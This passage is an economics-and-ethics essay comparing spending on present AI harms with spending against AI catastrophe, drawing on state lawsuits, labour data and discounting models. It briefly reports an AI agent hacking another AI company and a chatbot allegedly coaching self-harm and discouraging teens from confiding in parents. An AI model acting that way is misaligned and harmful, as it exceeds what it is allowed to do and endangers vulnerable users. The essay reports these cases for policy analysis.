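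Events have weakened the claim that AI acting against its makers' wishes is a fantasy. In July 2026 investigators discovered that an AI agent had hacked into another AI company. OpenAI refers to the episode in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The break-in was real, though far less serious than extinction. But the case for putting present victims first doesn't depend on AI being weak, since a more capable system can also do more damage now.

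The four remaining claims need different kinds of evidence: that present harms are certain, that they fall on people with little power, that people who work on these harms can check their results, and that focusing on speculative futures lets companies choose their own critics.

### How certain the harms are

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They say ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona also says the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. Florida had announced a similar case in June (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*), and California followed in November.

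The states still have to prove all this. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one set of accusations than to eight independent ones. All the incidents may also predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, says that some of those protections don't work as intended.

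OpenAI responded that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information or getting things done, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Readers can learn little from either figure about the small number of users in crisis.

The evidence on jobs is more systematic. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do, then tracked employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed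 occupations was therefore 81% (0.89 / 1.10) of what it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. This 19% gap was up from 15% a year earlier, mainly because firms had hired fewer young people.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, part of it appeared before ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But it kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Other explanations don't easily account for both facts.

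Other evidence shows smaller effects. Total employment in the ADP sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say this fits three 2025 studies, by Chandar, Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and Gimbel and colleagues, that found no widespread job losses in exposed work. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect on earnings or hours. But a brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, mentions studies that found lower hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

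It is certain that AI harms some people, but much less certain how many, how badly, and how much of the harm a given sum would prevent, which is what a funder most needs to know.

Present harms can also last. Bristow and colleagues object to the label "near-term" because discrimination will not end when more powerful AI arrives. Suppose biased hiring software costs job applicants $1 million a year indefinitely. Ending that loss is worth about $18 million at Nordhaus's discount rate of 5.5% and about $71 million at Stern's 1.4%. A low discount rate gives more weight to future generations, but it also raises the value of fixing a present harm that would otherwise continue.

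### Who is harmed and who is heard

Many critics from AI ethics don't accept that the aim is to produce the most total wellbeing. Bristow and colleagues describe these critics' values as egalitarian or prioritarian. A prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, in addition to counting the extra wellbeing that a dollar brings them. On this view, it matters that someone arrested because of a faulty face recognition match can't afford a lawyer, and that the company selling the software never has to meet him. Some critics suspect that wealthy people worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm likely to affect them.

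These critics fear what *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls "deferred justice," in which fairness has to wait until somebody has dealt with every speculative danger. Since new dangers can always appear, the wait might never end.

Longtermists can answer that future people have even less power. Present victims sometimes find powerful allies. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every American state over harm to children on its social networks. That is encouraging for people harmed by chatbots, but it is also a reason to think the next dollar of charity might do more where no attorney general is likely to act.

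One worry is that companies will choose their critics. A warning about superintelligence can flatter the firm it concerns by implying that its product is immensely powerful, and the firm doesn't have to do anything this year for a teenager or a data labeller in response. According to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a 2023 editorial in *Nature* complained that talk of doomsday allowed a narrow group of executives and technologists to dominate debate about regulation. Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and philanthropists with no stake in AI companies also signed a well-known statement on extinction risk that year. A related charge, that talk of doomsday distracts from present harms, depends on whether the two causes compete for the same attention.

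OpenAI did not choose the eight attorneys general who are suing it. Their suits combine complaints about harm to teenagers with complaints about rogue agents that hacked other companies, and Idaho's refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Some of the states also want courts to restrict self-improving AI unless its developer can show that it is aligned with human values, Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports. California's later suit also accuses the company of developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). At least in court, concern about catastrophe has not stopped the states from pursuing the company over present harms.

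### Results that people can check

A regulator who orders changes to a hiring program can compare whom it rejects before and after, and try something else if the changes fail. Someone who funds research to prevent extinction gets no comparable feedback, because the world looks the same whether the research worked or the danger was never real.

This seems the most useful of the four claims, because a funder who can measure results can also improve them. But it favours present harms only where someone measures the results. Malaria charities can say roughly what it costs to save a life. People who work on biased software or unsafe chatbots would have a stronger case if they had similar figures. Some work on dangerous AI can be checked too, for example by testing whether a new safeguard stops an agent from breaking out of a simulated network.

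### Bill Gates's climate memo

Gates (2025) revived something close to Schelling's argument in *Three tough truths about climate*, published on 28 October 2025, shortly before the United Nations climate summit in Brazil. He told the delegates that climate change was serious but would not end civilisation, and that they should judge policies by human welfare more than by temperature. He wanted governments to deal with climate change, disease and poverty in proportion to the suffering each causes.

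By Gates's count, health problems linked to poverty kill about eight million people a year, and hot weather kills about 500,000. Gavi, a fund that buys vaccines for poor countries, had prevented 19 million deaths for $22 billion, a little over $1,000 each, but faced a 25% cut in its funding for the next five years. Gates also cited work by the University of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab, which found that projected deaths from climate change fall by more than half once researchers account for economic growth in poor countries. Like Schelling, he therefore saw development as a form of protection against climate change.

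He did not ask anyone to abandon the long term. He still wanted to reach zero emissions, and he said he was putting more of his own money into making clean technology as cheap as dirty technology. He called energy innovation a good buy because it will help people later.

Worland (2025) wrote in *TIME* that the memo "ignited a firestorm". Some critics said that playing down emissions lets polluters avoid responsibility. In *How to Measure Climate Progress*, the climate economist Gernot Wagner answered that giving up fossil fuels is itself the best route to prosperity, so Gates had drawn the wrong contrast. Hulme (2025), a scholar of climate change who had made arguments similar to Gates's for years, was more sympathetic. In *‘Three Tough Truths About Climate’*, he restated the first of Gates's truths as the claim that the risk is real but "not existential".

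People disagree about that claim when it is applied to AI. Gates could compare deaths from heat with deaths from malaria because he had already set aside the end of civilisation. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast can reason about AI in the same way, but someone who accepts Ord's 10% cannot. Gates's rule about proportion also needs care in either field, because a problem may cause enormous suffering and still be a poor place for the next dollar if nobody knows how to reduce it. His own figures for Gavi use the better test of what each dollar achieves.

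### The reply from the long-term side

Defenders of long-term priorities can accept that present harms are real and that certainty makes preventing them more valuable, but they deny that certainty alone is enough to put present harms first. Going from a 0.1% chance to a certainty multiplies the expected loss by 1,000, and the losses being compared may differ in size by far more than that. A 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million deaths, which is larger than the loss from a disaster that is sure to kill 1,000.

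Schelling's comparison also assumes that later generations will be richer. Rendall argues in *Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy* that even if this is true on average, it is no reason to discount losses in the futures where it is false. Those futures include any in which AI has killed everyone.

Cost matters as well as scale. Under Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, AI safety spending saves a life for about $12,500, counting only people now alive. Supporters of a project against present AI harms would have to show that it does better. The critics can answer that the $12,500 figure depends on a guess that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk. If it removed only 0.01%, the cost would be $1.25 million a life, and results from the next few years are unlikely to show which figure is closer.

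People harmed by AI today would also be victims of an AI catastrophe. A 16-year-old girl harmed by a chatbot in 2026 will be 26 in 2036, and if AI causes human extinction that year, she will die with everyone else. She therefore has an interest in spending on both present harms and catastrophe prevention. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road crash is about 1%. If the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1%, she has more to fear from traffic, and might reasonably want the money spent on safer chatbots. If Ord's estimate of 10% is right, AI is a far greater threat to her life than cars, and she has good reason to want much of the budget spent on preventing the catastrophe.

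## The case for applying ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Governments already make comparisons much like the one between a teenager's chance of dying in a road crash and her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. A transport official choosing between a crash barrier and a new airline safety rule estimates how many deaths each would prevent, puts a dollar value on preventing them, discounts at the official rate and checks whether the benefit exceeds the cost. She does not have to decide what humanity owes to people in the year 3000. Some economists and philosophers want to treat AI catastrophe the same way. They mostly count only people alive now, and they still conclude that governments spend far too little on preventing it.

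More than 90% of the climate damage projected in the Stern Review falls after 2200, so a government that counted only living people would ignore nearly all of it. The same government would still have a reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, because the catastrophe might kill the people who pay to prevent it.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life, which is the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. It is not a price at which anyone would agree to die, and it doesn't measure what a particular person is worth.

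Shulman and Thornley describe how researchers estimate the value of a statistical life. Some ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. Others look at what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or at how much extra employers pay for dangerous work such as servicing nuclear reactors. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

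Agencies discount future costs and benefits. The Environmental Protection Agency uses rates of 2% and 3%, and the White House office that reviews regulations has told agencies to try 3% and 7%. At 7%, preventing a death ten years from now counts for about half as much as preventing one today.

### A package that passes

Shulman and Thornley start with Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from an engineered pandemic, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance of a disaster that kills five billion people or more. If the risk is the same in every decade, the chance over the next ten years is 1.85%. Since five billion is more than half the world's population, each American has about a 1% chance of dying this way within the decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying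 in a car accident. Shulman and Thornley admit that the danger from AI and pandemics may lie mostly in later decades.

They then propose a package of measures for the US government, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

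The package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest official value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Ten years of discounting at 7% reduces this to $646 billion, which is still enough for the package to pass a cost-benefit test. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package would pass even if only their benefits were counted. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, the standard value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

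AI accounts for only about $10 billion of the cost, though, and most of the rest pays for defences against pandemics, so the package could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI part achieved nothing. On the same cautious assumptions, the AI spending would pass by itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody has shown that the spending would achieve it.

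### Jones's model

Testing whether a package is worth buying doesn't show how large the budget should be. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) tries to work out the right amount. He had asked in an earlier paper how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. Here he assumes that companies will develop advanced AI anyway.

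Jones starts with the response to Covid-19, in which the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a life is worth $10 million, each American should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove the danger, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

In his model, one person stands for the whole population. She has an income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest. At the end of a period lasting T years, humanity either goes extinct or survives. She chooses x to maximize

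u(y − x) + (1 − p(x)) × b × V

where u is her wellbeing from consumption now, p(x) is the extinction risk, V is her wellbeing over the rest of her life if she survives, and b discounts V because it comes later. (Jones writes the extinction risk as δ and uses η for an elasticity. Here δ and η keep their earlier meanings, so p and E replace them.) At the best budget, the last dollar of spending costs her as much wellbeing as it gains her through a better chance of survival. After some rearranging this becomes

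s / (1 − s) = E × p × v

Here s is the share of GDP that goes to safety. E is the elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term, v, is the value of her remaining life in years of consumption. The average American consumed about $56,000 in 2023, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones guesses that E is at least 0.01 and takes 1% for the risk, which gives

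0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

or a budget of about 1.8% of GDP.

A more exact answer requires an assumption about how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones supposes that money can remove only part of the risk, and that each extra dollar removes less than the one before:

p = p₀ × [1 − m + m × (1 − f)^(T × s)]

The risk with no spending is p₀. Spending could remove at most a share m of that risk, and spending one full year of GDP would eliminate a fraction f of the removable part. The exponent T × s is total spending, measured in years of GDP.

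In the baseline, p₀ is 1%, m and f are both one half, and the danger is ten years away. Pure time preference (δ) is about 1% a year, η is 2, and the model gives no weight to future generations. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total. This spending removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a total risk of 0.67%. The 15.8% figure is far above 1.8% mainly because the elasticity in the full model is 0.275 at this point, not 0.01.

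| Change from the baseline | Best budget (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable part | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable part | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 |
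| Danger is 5 years away | 16.9 |
| Danger is 20 years away | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 |

If spending is more effective, the best budget can be lower, because a smaller sum then achieves most of the possible benefit. In the last row, Jones adds a future generation as large as the present population and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random ones. The risk varied from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%.

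The zeros come from simulations that combine a low risk with ineffective spending. As a rule of thumb, any spending is worthwhile only if

f × T × W > 1

where W is what people would pay to remove the whole removable part of the risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If m or f is a fifth as large, the product falls to 0.6 and the best budget is zero. The same happens if the risk is 0.1%, the figure Greaves and MacAskill assumed. The proportion of zeros therefore depends on the ranges Jones chose. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, it fell to 12.8%.

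One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he could not name the right amount to spend but that it was far above current spending.

### A mismatch in the published figures

The percentages appear much too high. Jones counts ten years of spending when he works out how far the risk falls, but only one year of it when he weighs the cost. By his own numbers, people would pay 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate all of the removable risk, which is 6% a year for ten years. A budget of 15.8% a year costs more than twice as much and removes only two-thirds of that risk.

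A simpler check is to consider only the first $1 billion of spending, since the first dollars do the most good. On Jones's baseline assumptions, and with American GDP at about $31 trillion, that $1 billion lowers the 1% risk by about one in nine million. Among 340 million Americans, this saves 38 lives on average, worth $380 million at $10 million each. That is less than the $1 billion spent, so the spending fails an ordinary cost-benefit test.

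If the model includes the cost of all ten years, the best budget in the baseline case is zero, and it stays at zero unless the risk is above about 2.4%. The share of simulations in which the best budget is zero would also rise well above a third. At a risk of 10% over the decade, the best budget would be 15.8% of GDP.

Money for AI safety may still be well spent. Jones's baseline assumes that an entire year of American GDP would remove only a quarter of the risk, which is very pessimistic about the first few billion dollars. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk, about 900 times as much as the first billion removes in Jones's model. If they are right and the risk is 1%, the first billion saves 34,000 American lives, worth $340 billion. Early money may well be unusually productive in a field where, by Shulman and Thornley's estimate, the world was spending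 less than $100 million a year. But the case for a large budget depends much more on how much risk the money removes than on the value of a life, and there is far less evidence about how much it removes.

### How much risk would be worth running

Safety research might also fail to remove the danger, in which case the choice is whether to build the technology at all. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a planner who can keep human control and have consumption grow by 1.75% a year, or let AI run the economy and have it grow by 30%. The AI either kills everyone at once or serves humanity perfectly forever. In their main case the planner discounts wellbeing at 3% a year and has an η of 1.5. She accepts the gamble only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage of the paper gives 0.0028%, a slip for a probability of 0.0028.)

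The planner counts future people, but discounting at 3% a year puts about 95% of the weight on the first century. The choice of η matters more. When η is above 1, the formula puts a ceiling on wellbeing, and people who are already rich are close to it. Decades of 30% growth add very little, so almost no risk is worth taking. The planner accepts a risk of up to 45% when η is 1, where there is no ceiling, but only about one in 87,000 when η is 2.

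The 0.28% figure would make a poor safety standard because it also depends on how far above bare survival people live today. Growiec and Prettner's results are consistent with starting consumption about 47,000 times the minimum, as if the average person consumed $47,000 a year and could survive on one dollar. If the minimum were $1,000 a year, the same planner would accept a risk of about 9%.

Growiec and Prettner's case for more spending is less fragile. Even the planner with an η of 1, who would accept a gamble with a 45% risk of extinction, would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk, because she would lose all the growth she hopes for if humanity went extinct. But that figure assumes the spending would remove the risk completely, and no available measure can do that.

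### Guesses about the risk and the remedy

Critics of long-term spending object that the inputs are guesses. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari points out that people could count Covid deaths and that the cost of fighting the disease was fairly clear. Jones relies partly on a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari warns that survey answers can change with the wording and that people are often overconfident. He also quotes a critic who accuses the survey's organizers of wanting to cause alarm.

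Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, suggests that a planner might dislike unknown odds more than known ones. Such a planner could choose the budget that does best under the worst odds they find plausible. This rule would not settle how much to spend, because the worst case might be a 10% chance of extinction, which favours heavy spending, or safety research that achieves nothing, which favours none.

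The cost of safety is also hard to separate from the cost of slower progress. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how companies develop AI, so people would lose useful products as well as tax money. The economist Joshua Gans writes in *i think we will be ok* that the only known remedy is to slow AI development dramatically, and that nobody will do it because AI is too valuable. He adds that people have no reason to threaten a valuable AI system, so it would have no reason to kill them in self-defence. He would worry more about malicious people using weaker systems.

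Gans's argument deals with only one motive. An AI system that needed energy or land for some other goal could endanger people who posed no threat to it. Jones's argument also doesn't depend on a machine rebelling, since one of his examples is a person who uses AI to design a virus deadlier than smallpox.

### Scaling the value of a life to extinction

Agencies estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, such as a 1-in-10,000 chance that a worker dies on a building site. Jones applies that value to a risk 100 times as large. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the smaller risk may not have $100,000 to avoid the larger one. His model partly allows for this, because each dollar becomes harder to give up as consumption falls.

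Jones also assumes that losing everybody is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tests this assumption against what the United States spends on stopping asteroids. She estimates that spending about $3 billion has halved the danger. Over ten years, this lowers the chance that an asteroid wipes out the American population by about 1.2 in 100,000, which saves roughly 4,000 lives on average. The government therefore acted as if each life were worth about $750,000, a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

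Her calculation treats a strike on one American city as if it killed everyone in the country. Without those smaller strikes, the figure is about $1.2 million, which is still low. But low spending does not prove people care little about extinction. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that voters may struggle to judge whether spending on a very rare danger is adequate, and that they would find this even harder with AI.

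Governments also have a reason to leave extinction prevention to other countries. Crash barriers mainly protect drivers in the country that builds them, but preventing extinction protects everybody, including countries that paid nothing. This free-riding would explain low spending even if every government valued its citizens' lives at the full $10 million.

Others think that adding up individual deaths understates how bad extinction would be. In a separate paper, Growiec and Prettner argue that humanity should be warier of extinction than individuals are of their own deaths, because after an ordinary death other people can still have children.

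### What counting only the living leaves out

Longtermists think cost-benefit analysis misses most of what extinction would destroy. Greaves and MacAskill's conservative estimate is that 10^14 people are still to come, more than 12,000 for each person alive today.

Counting future generations raises the best budget by much less than it raises the value at stake, because each additional dollar removes less risk. In Jones's published results, counting one future generation triples the value at stake but does not quite double the budget. Counting that generation matters more when the benefits to living people alone would not justify any spending. When the model includes the cost of all ten years, adding that generation raises the baseline budget from zero to about 2.7% of GDP.

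Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they think it is the wrong basis for government policy because it would demand too much. If the loss of future generations outweighs almost everything else, a government should make extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in the risk. It might have to pay scientists high salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous research, or maintain underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It would also have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would remove any government that tried to do this.

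"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" argues that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gives great weight to future generations. The best measures for preventing extinction also save many living people, so they pass a cost-benefit test on those grounds alone. Later measures add less once these are in place. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ escapes this decade and a 10% chance that an escaped germ ends humanity, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, which would remove half a percentage point. Early detection might then halve the second, which would remove only another quarter of a point.

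Refuges are an exception because a well-stocked bunker would save very few of the people now alive, though its occupants might rebuild civilization. Shulman and Thornley would let governments count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more, but Shulman and Thornley want them to promise not to lobby for more spending than citizens would support.

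The compromise is politically attractive, but it leaves future people dependent on the generosity of today's voters. It also works only if the best measures pass a cost-benefit test that excludes future people. For AI, that depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

### Putting a present harm through the same test

The American government could require chatbot companies to refer conversations about suicide to trained staff. If the rule cost $200 million a year and each life saved were valued at $11.8 million, it would need to prevent at least 17 deaths a year for its benefits to exceed its costs. The discount rate would hardly matter, because the costs and benefits would come in the same year.

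The same $200 million could instead fund research to prevent an AI catastrophe ten years from now. At a 3% discount rate, the research has to save 23 American lives on average, which means lowering the chance of extinction by about one in 15 million. The table compares the two projects, using invented results for the chatbot rule.

| Use of $200 million | American lives saved, on average | Benefit per dollar |
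|---|---|---|
| Chatbot rule, if it works well | 40 | $2.36 |
| Chatbot rule, if it works badly | 10 | $0.59 |
| AI safety, on Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions | 680 | $30 |
| AI safety, on Jones's baseline assumptions | 8 | $0.33 |

Only the chatbot rule would produce results the government could check within a few years. But someone who thought Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions had only a 10% chance of being right, and that the research would otherwise achieve nothing, would still expect the research to return about $3 per dollar, slightly more than the chatbot rule provides when it works well. At a 5% chance, the chatbot rule would be better.

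Harms that do not kill anyone are harder to include in a cost-benefit analysis. If biased software rejects a woman and an equally good male applicant gets the job, he gains the salary she loses, so simply adding up gains and losses gives almost no loss to society. Agencies can correct for this by asking what people would pay to prevent an injustice to someone else. Shulman and Thornley mention that the US Department of Justice counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. An agency could treat discrimination by software the same way.

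The method has a more basic bias towards richer people. Chevalier notes that estimates of the value of a life are about half as high in Europe as in America, in line with incomes. By that logic, protecting a Kenyan data labeller is worth much less than protecting a Californian programmer, the opposite of what AI ethics critics want.

A charitable foundation also needs a stricter test than a government does. A project can pass a cost-benefit test at $11.8 million per life and still save far fewer people than the same money would save if spent on bednets.

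## Should ethics, markets or voters set the discount rate?

Officials who run cost-benefit tests look up the discount rate in a government manual, but economists disagree about how to choose that rate. Stern used the prescriptive approach, which decides by moral argument how much weight later wellbeing deserves and builds the rate up from there. Nordhaus used the descriptive approach, which takes the rate from what savers and investors earn in real markets. The labels come from a 1996 chapter on discounting that the American economist Kenneth Arrow wrote as lead author for the United Nations climate panel.

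### What market returns can reveal

If an economy is saving exactly the right amount, the return on one more dollar of investment must equal δ + ηg, because a higher return would be a reason to save more and a lower one a reason to save less. Suppose an economist assumes that real economies are close to this position and sees investments earning 5.5% while consumption grows by 2%. She can then conclude that δ + η × 2% = 5.5%.

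This is one equation with two unknowns, so many pairs of values fit equally well. Kelleher explains that Nordhaus dealt with the problem by defending a value for one unknown and inferring the other.

| η | δ that fits | Weight of a unit of wellbeing in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 23% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 3% |

All three pairs discount a future dollar at 5.5%, so a planner who cares only about money doesn't need to choose between them. But economists discount wellbeing at δ alone, and the top row gives future wellbeing 28 times as much weight as the bottom row does. Market returns therefore can't determine how much a death in 2126 or human extinction should count, so somebody has to choose δ or η on other grounds.

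The answer also depends on which market the economist looks at. American agencies have long used a rate of 7%, which represents the average pre-tax return on private capital, according to the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*. When the White House proposed 1.7% in 2023, it started instead from the return on government debt.

### Arguments for a positive rate

The most practical argument for using a market rate is that a government could invest its climate money at 5.5% instead and leave the proceeds to future people. Kelleher replies, crediting Broome, that the 5.5% is the investor's return and leaves out the investment's effects on everyone else. A coal mine can pay its owners well and still make the world poorer. A charitable foundation that bought shares in AI companies, planning to spend the profits on AI safety later, would have the same problem, because its returns would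 not include any danger the companies created in the meantime.

Another argument is that people prefer to receive benefits sooner, and that a democratic government should respect this preference. Ramsey included δ in his formulas partly for that reason, as Beard and Kaczmarek explain in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. Elsewhere he sounded almost content with discounting, writing that the world will one day cool and everything will die, but that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing".

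Most evidence of impatience concerns people's own lives. A man who puts off going to the dentist accepts more pain later in return for less now, but it doesn't follow that he may impose the later pain on a stranger. Some economists have tried to avoid this problem by studying governments instead of individuals. Anthoff, Tol and Yohe inferred δ and η from growth and interest rates, assuming that governments had invested as much as their own values recommended. Kelleher accepts that this could, at best, show what a nation values, but he denies that it makes moral argument irrelevant. He finds economists' reasons for thinking it does "breezy or unstated altogether".

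Arrow objected that a δ of zero would require too much sacrifice from whoever is alive first. Suppose one generation can give up some wellbeing to raise the wellbeing of every later generation by a small, constant amount. If humanity lasts another million years, about 33,000 generations of 30 years each will benefit. With no pure time preference, the first generation ought to make the sacrifice even if each later one gains only a ten-thousandth of what the first gave up. Each later generation then faces the same choice. Even a low δ makes the sacrifice much harder to justify. At Stern's 0.1% a year, each later generation would have to gain about 3% of what the first one lost, and at 1% a year, about 35%.

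Dasgupta's complaint about the savings rate implied by Stern's values was a version of this objection, and Smith's recalculation weakened it. The philosopher Christian Tarsney replies more generally that helping everyone who is poor today would also demand a great deal of rich people, yet nobody treats that as a reason to discount the welfare of people far away. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* responds that full concern for the far future would demand vastly more. Rich countries could end extreme poverty at a modest cost if they acted together, whereas full concern for the far future would make people now alive "slaves to the future".

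That may be true, but it is better treated as a limit on how much anyone has to give up than as a discount on the value of later lives. Greaves and MacAskill include such a limit in their argument by asking only for modest sacrifices. The objection also has less force when a funder is dividing a fixed AI budget, because the split changes who goes without but not the total spent. If the funder moves money to long-term research, people whom AI is harming now lose out, and they may be in no position to bear the loss.

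A zero rate also has a technical problem. If the future never ends, a world where everyone is moderately happy and one where everyone is very happy both contain infinite wellbeing, so adding up wellbeing can't rank them. The economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that anyone who accepts certain plausible rules for comparing endless futures has to discount. Broome thinks this counts against one of the rules. A planner who assumes a constant yearly chance of extinction, however small, avoids the problem because the expected total is then finite.

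Philosophers have found the argument from relationships hardest to dismiss. Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, and Andreas Mogensen (2022) suggests that something similar holds for a whole generation. The next generation consists of the present generation's children, and later generations are increasingly distant relatives. He writes that nobody in the future is a stranger to "the world community now", but some people are closer kin than others. He calls giving less weight to more distant generations on these grounds discounting for kinship.

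Mogensen points out that it cannot fully justify a rate per year, since it depends on distance in the family tree. If concern halves with each generation, the annual rate is about 3.5% when people have children at 20 and about 1.8% when they have them at 40. A person born in 2200 would then matter more if her ancestors had children late, which would be odd. Parfit's allowance for extra concern that levels off after a few generations seems to fit the intuition better. It also does little to favour present AI harms over an AI catastrophe in the next few decades, because many of the people who would die in the catastrophe are children today.

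Beard and Kaczmarek also suggest that it may be unfair to ask today's rich to deal with the poverty of a much richer future. A wealthy Victorian may have been better off than many poor people are now, but paying to relieve poverty in the 2020s would have been a heavy burden for her, and today's billionaires could do it far more easily. This argument works for problems that later people can solve for themselves, but not for an extinction in 2040, which nobody in 2150 could go back and prevent. Beard and Kaczmarek defend a preference for present wellbeing, yet they conclude that it probably does not weaken the case for reducing existential risk.

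### Ranking futures and pricing a tax

Kelleher thinks much of the philosophers' criticism of Nordhaus does not apply, because Nordhaus may have been answering a different question. Stern and most philosophers want to rank possible futures from best to worst, which requires knowing how much each person's wellbeing counts. On Kelleher's reading, Nordhaus wants to find the tax that would correct for a missing market.

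A driver who burns petrol today harms people who are not yet born and cannot pay her to stop. Suppose someone in 2126 could pay her, and would give $1,000 to be spared the harm from one tonne of carbon dioxide. To pay the driver now, this person would need a loan that comes due in 2126. At 5.5% interest, a repayment of $1,000 supports a loan of $4.73, so this is the most they could offer her. The tax on a tonne is the sum of the offers from everyone it will harm, and a driver who has to pay it will behave much as she would have if the offers had been real. The calculation uses an interest rate because the driver can put money in the bank, and so values a dollar today more than a dollar later, not because anyone has judged that people in 2126 matter less.

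This defends Nordhaus against the charge of simple bias, but Kelleher leaves him with three other things to justify. First, the correct interest rates are those of an economy that has already dealt with its pollution. Nobody can observe those rates, so Nordhaus has to assume that the real economy and this ideal one follow the same underlying preferences. Second, he gives the present generation the right to pollute. If future people had a right to a stable climate, the driver would have to buy their permission. Third, people today are paid for cutting emissions in the imagined bargain, but Nordhaus recommends the tax without the payment, so they come out as losers in his calculations.

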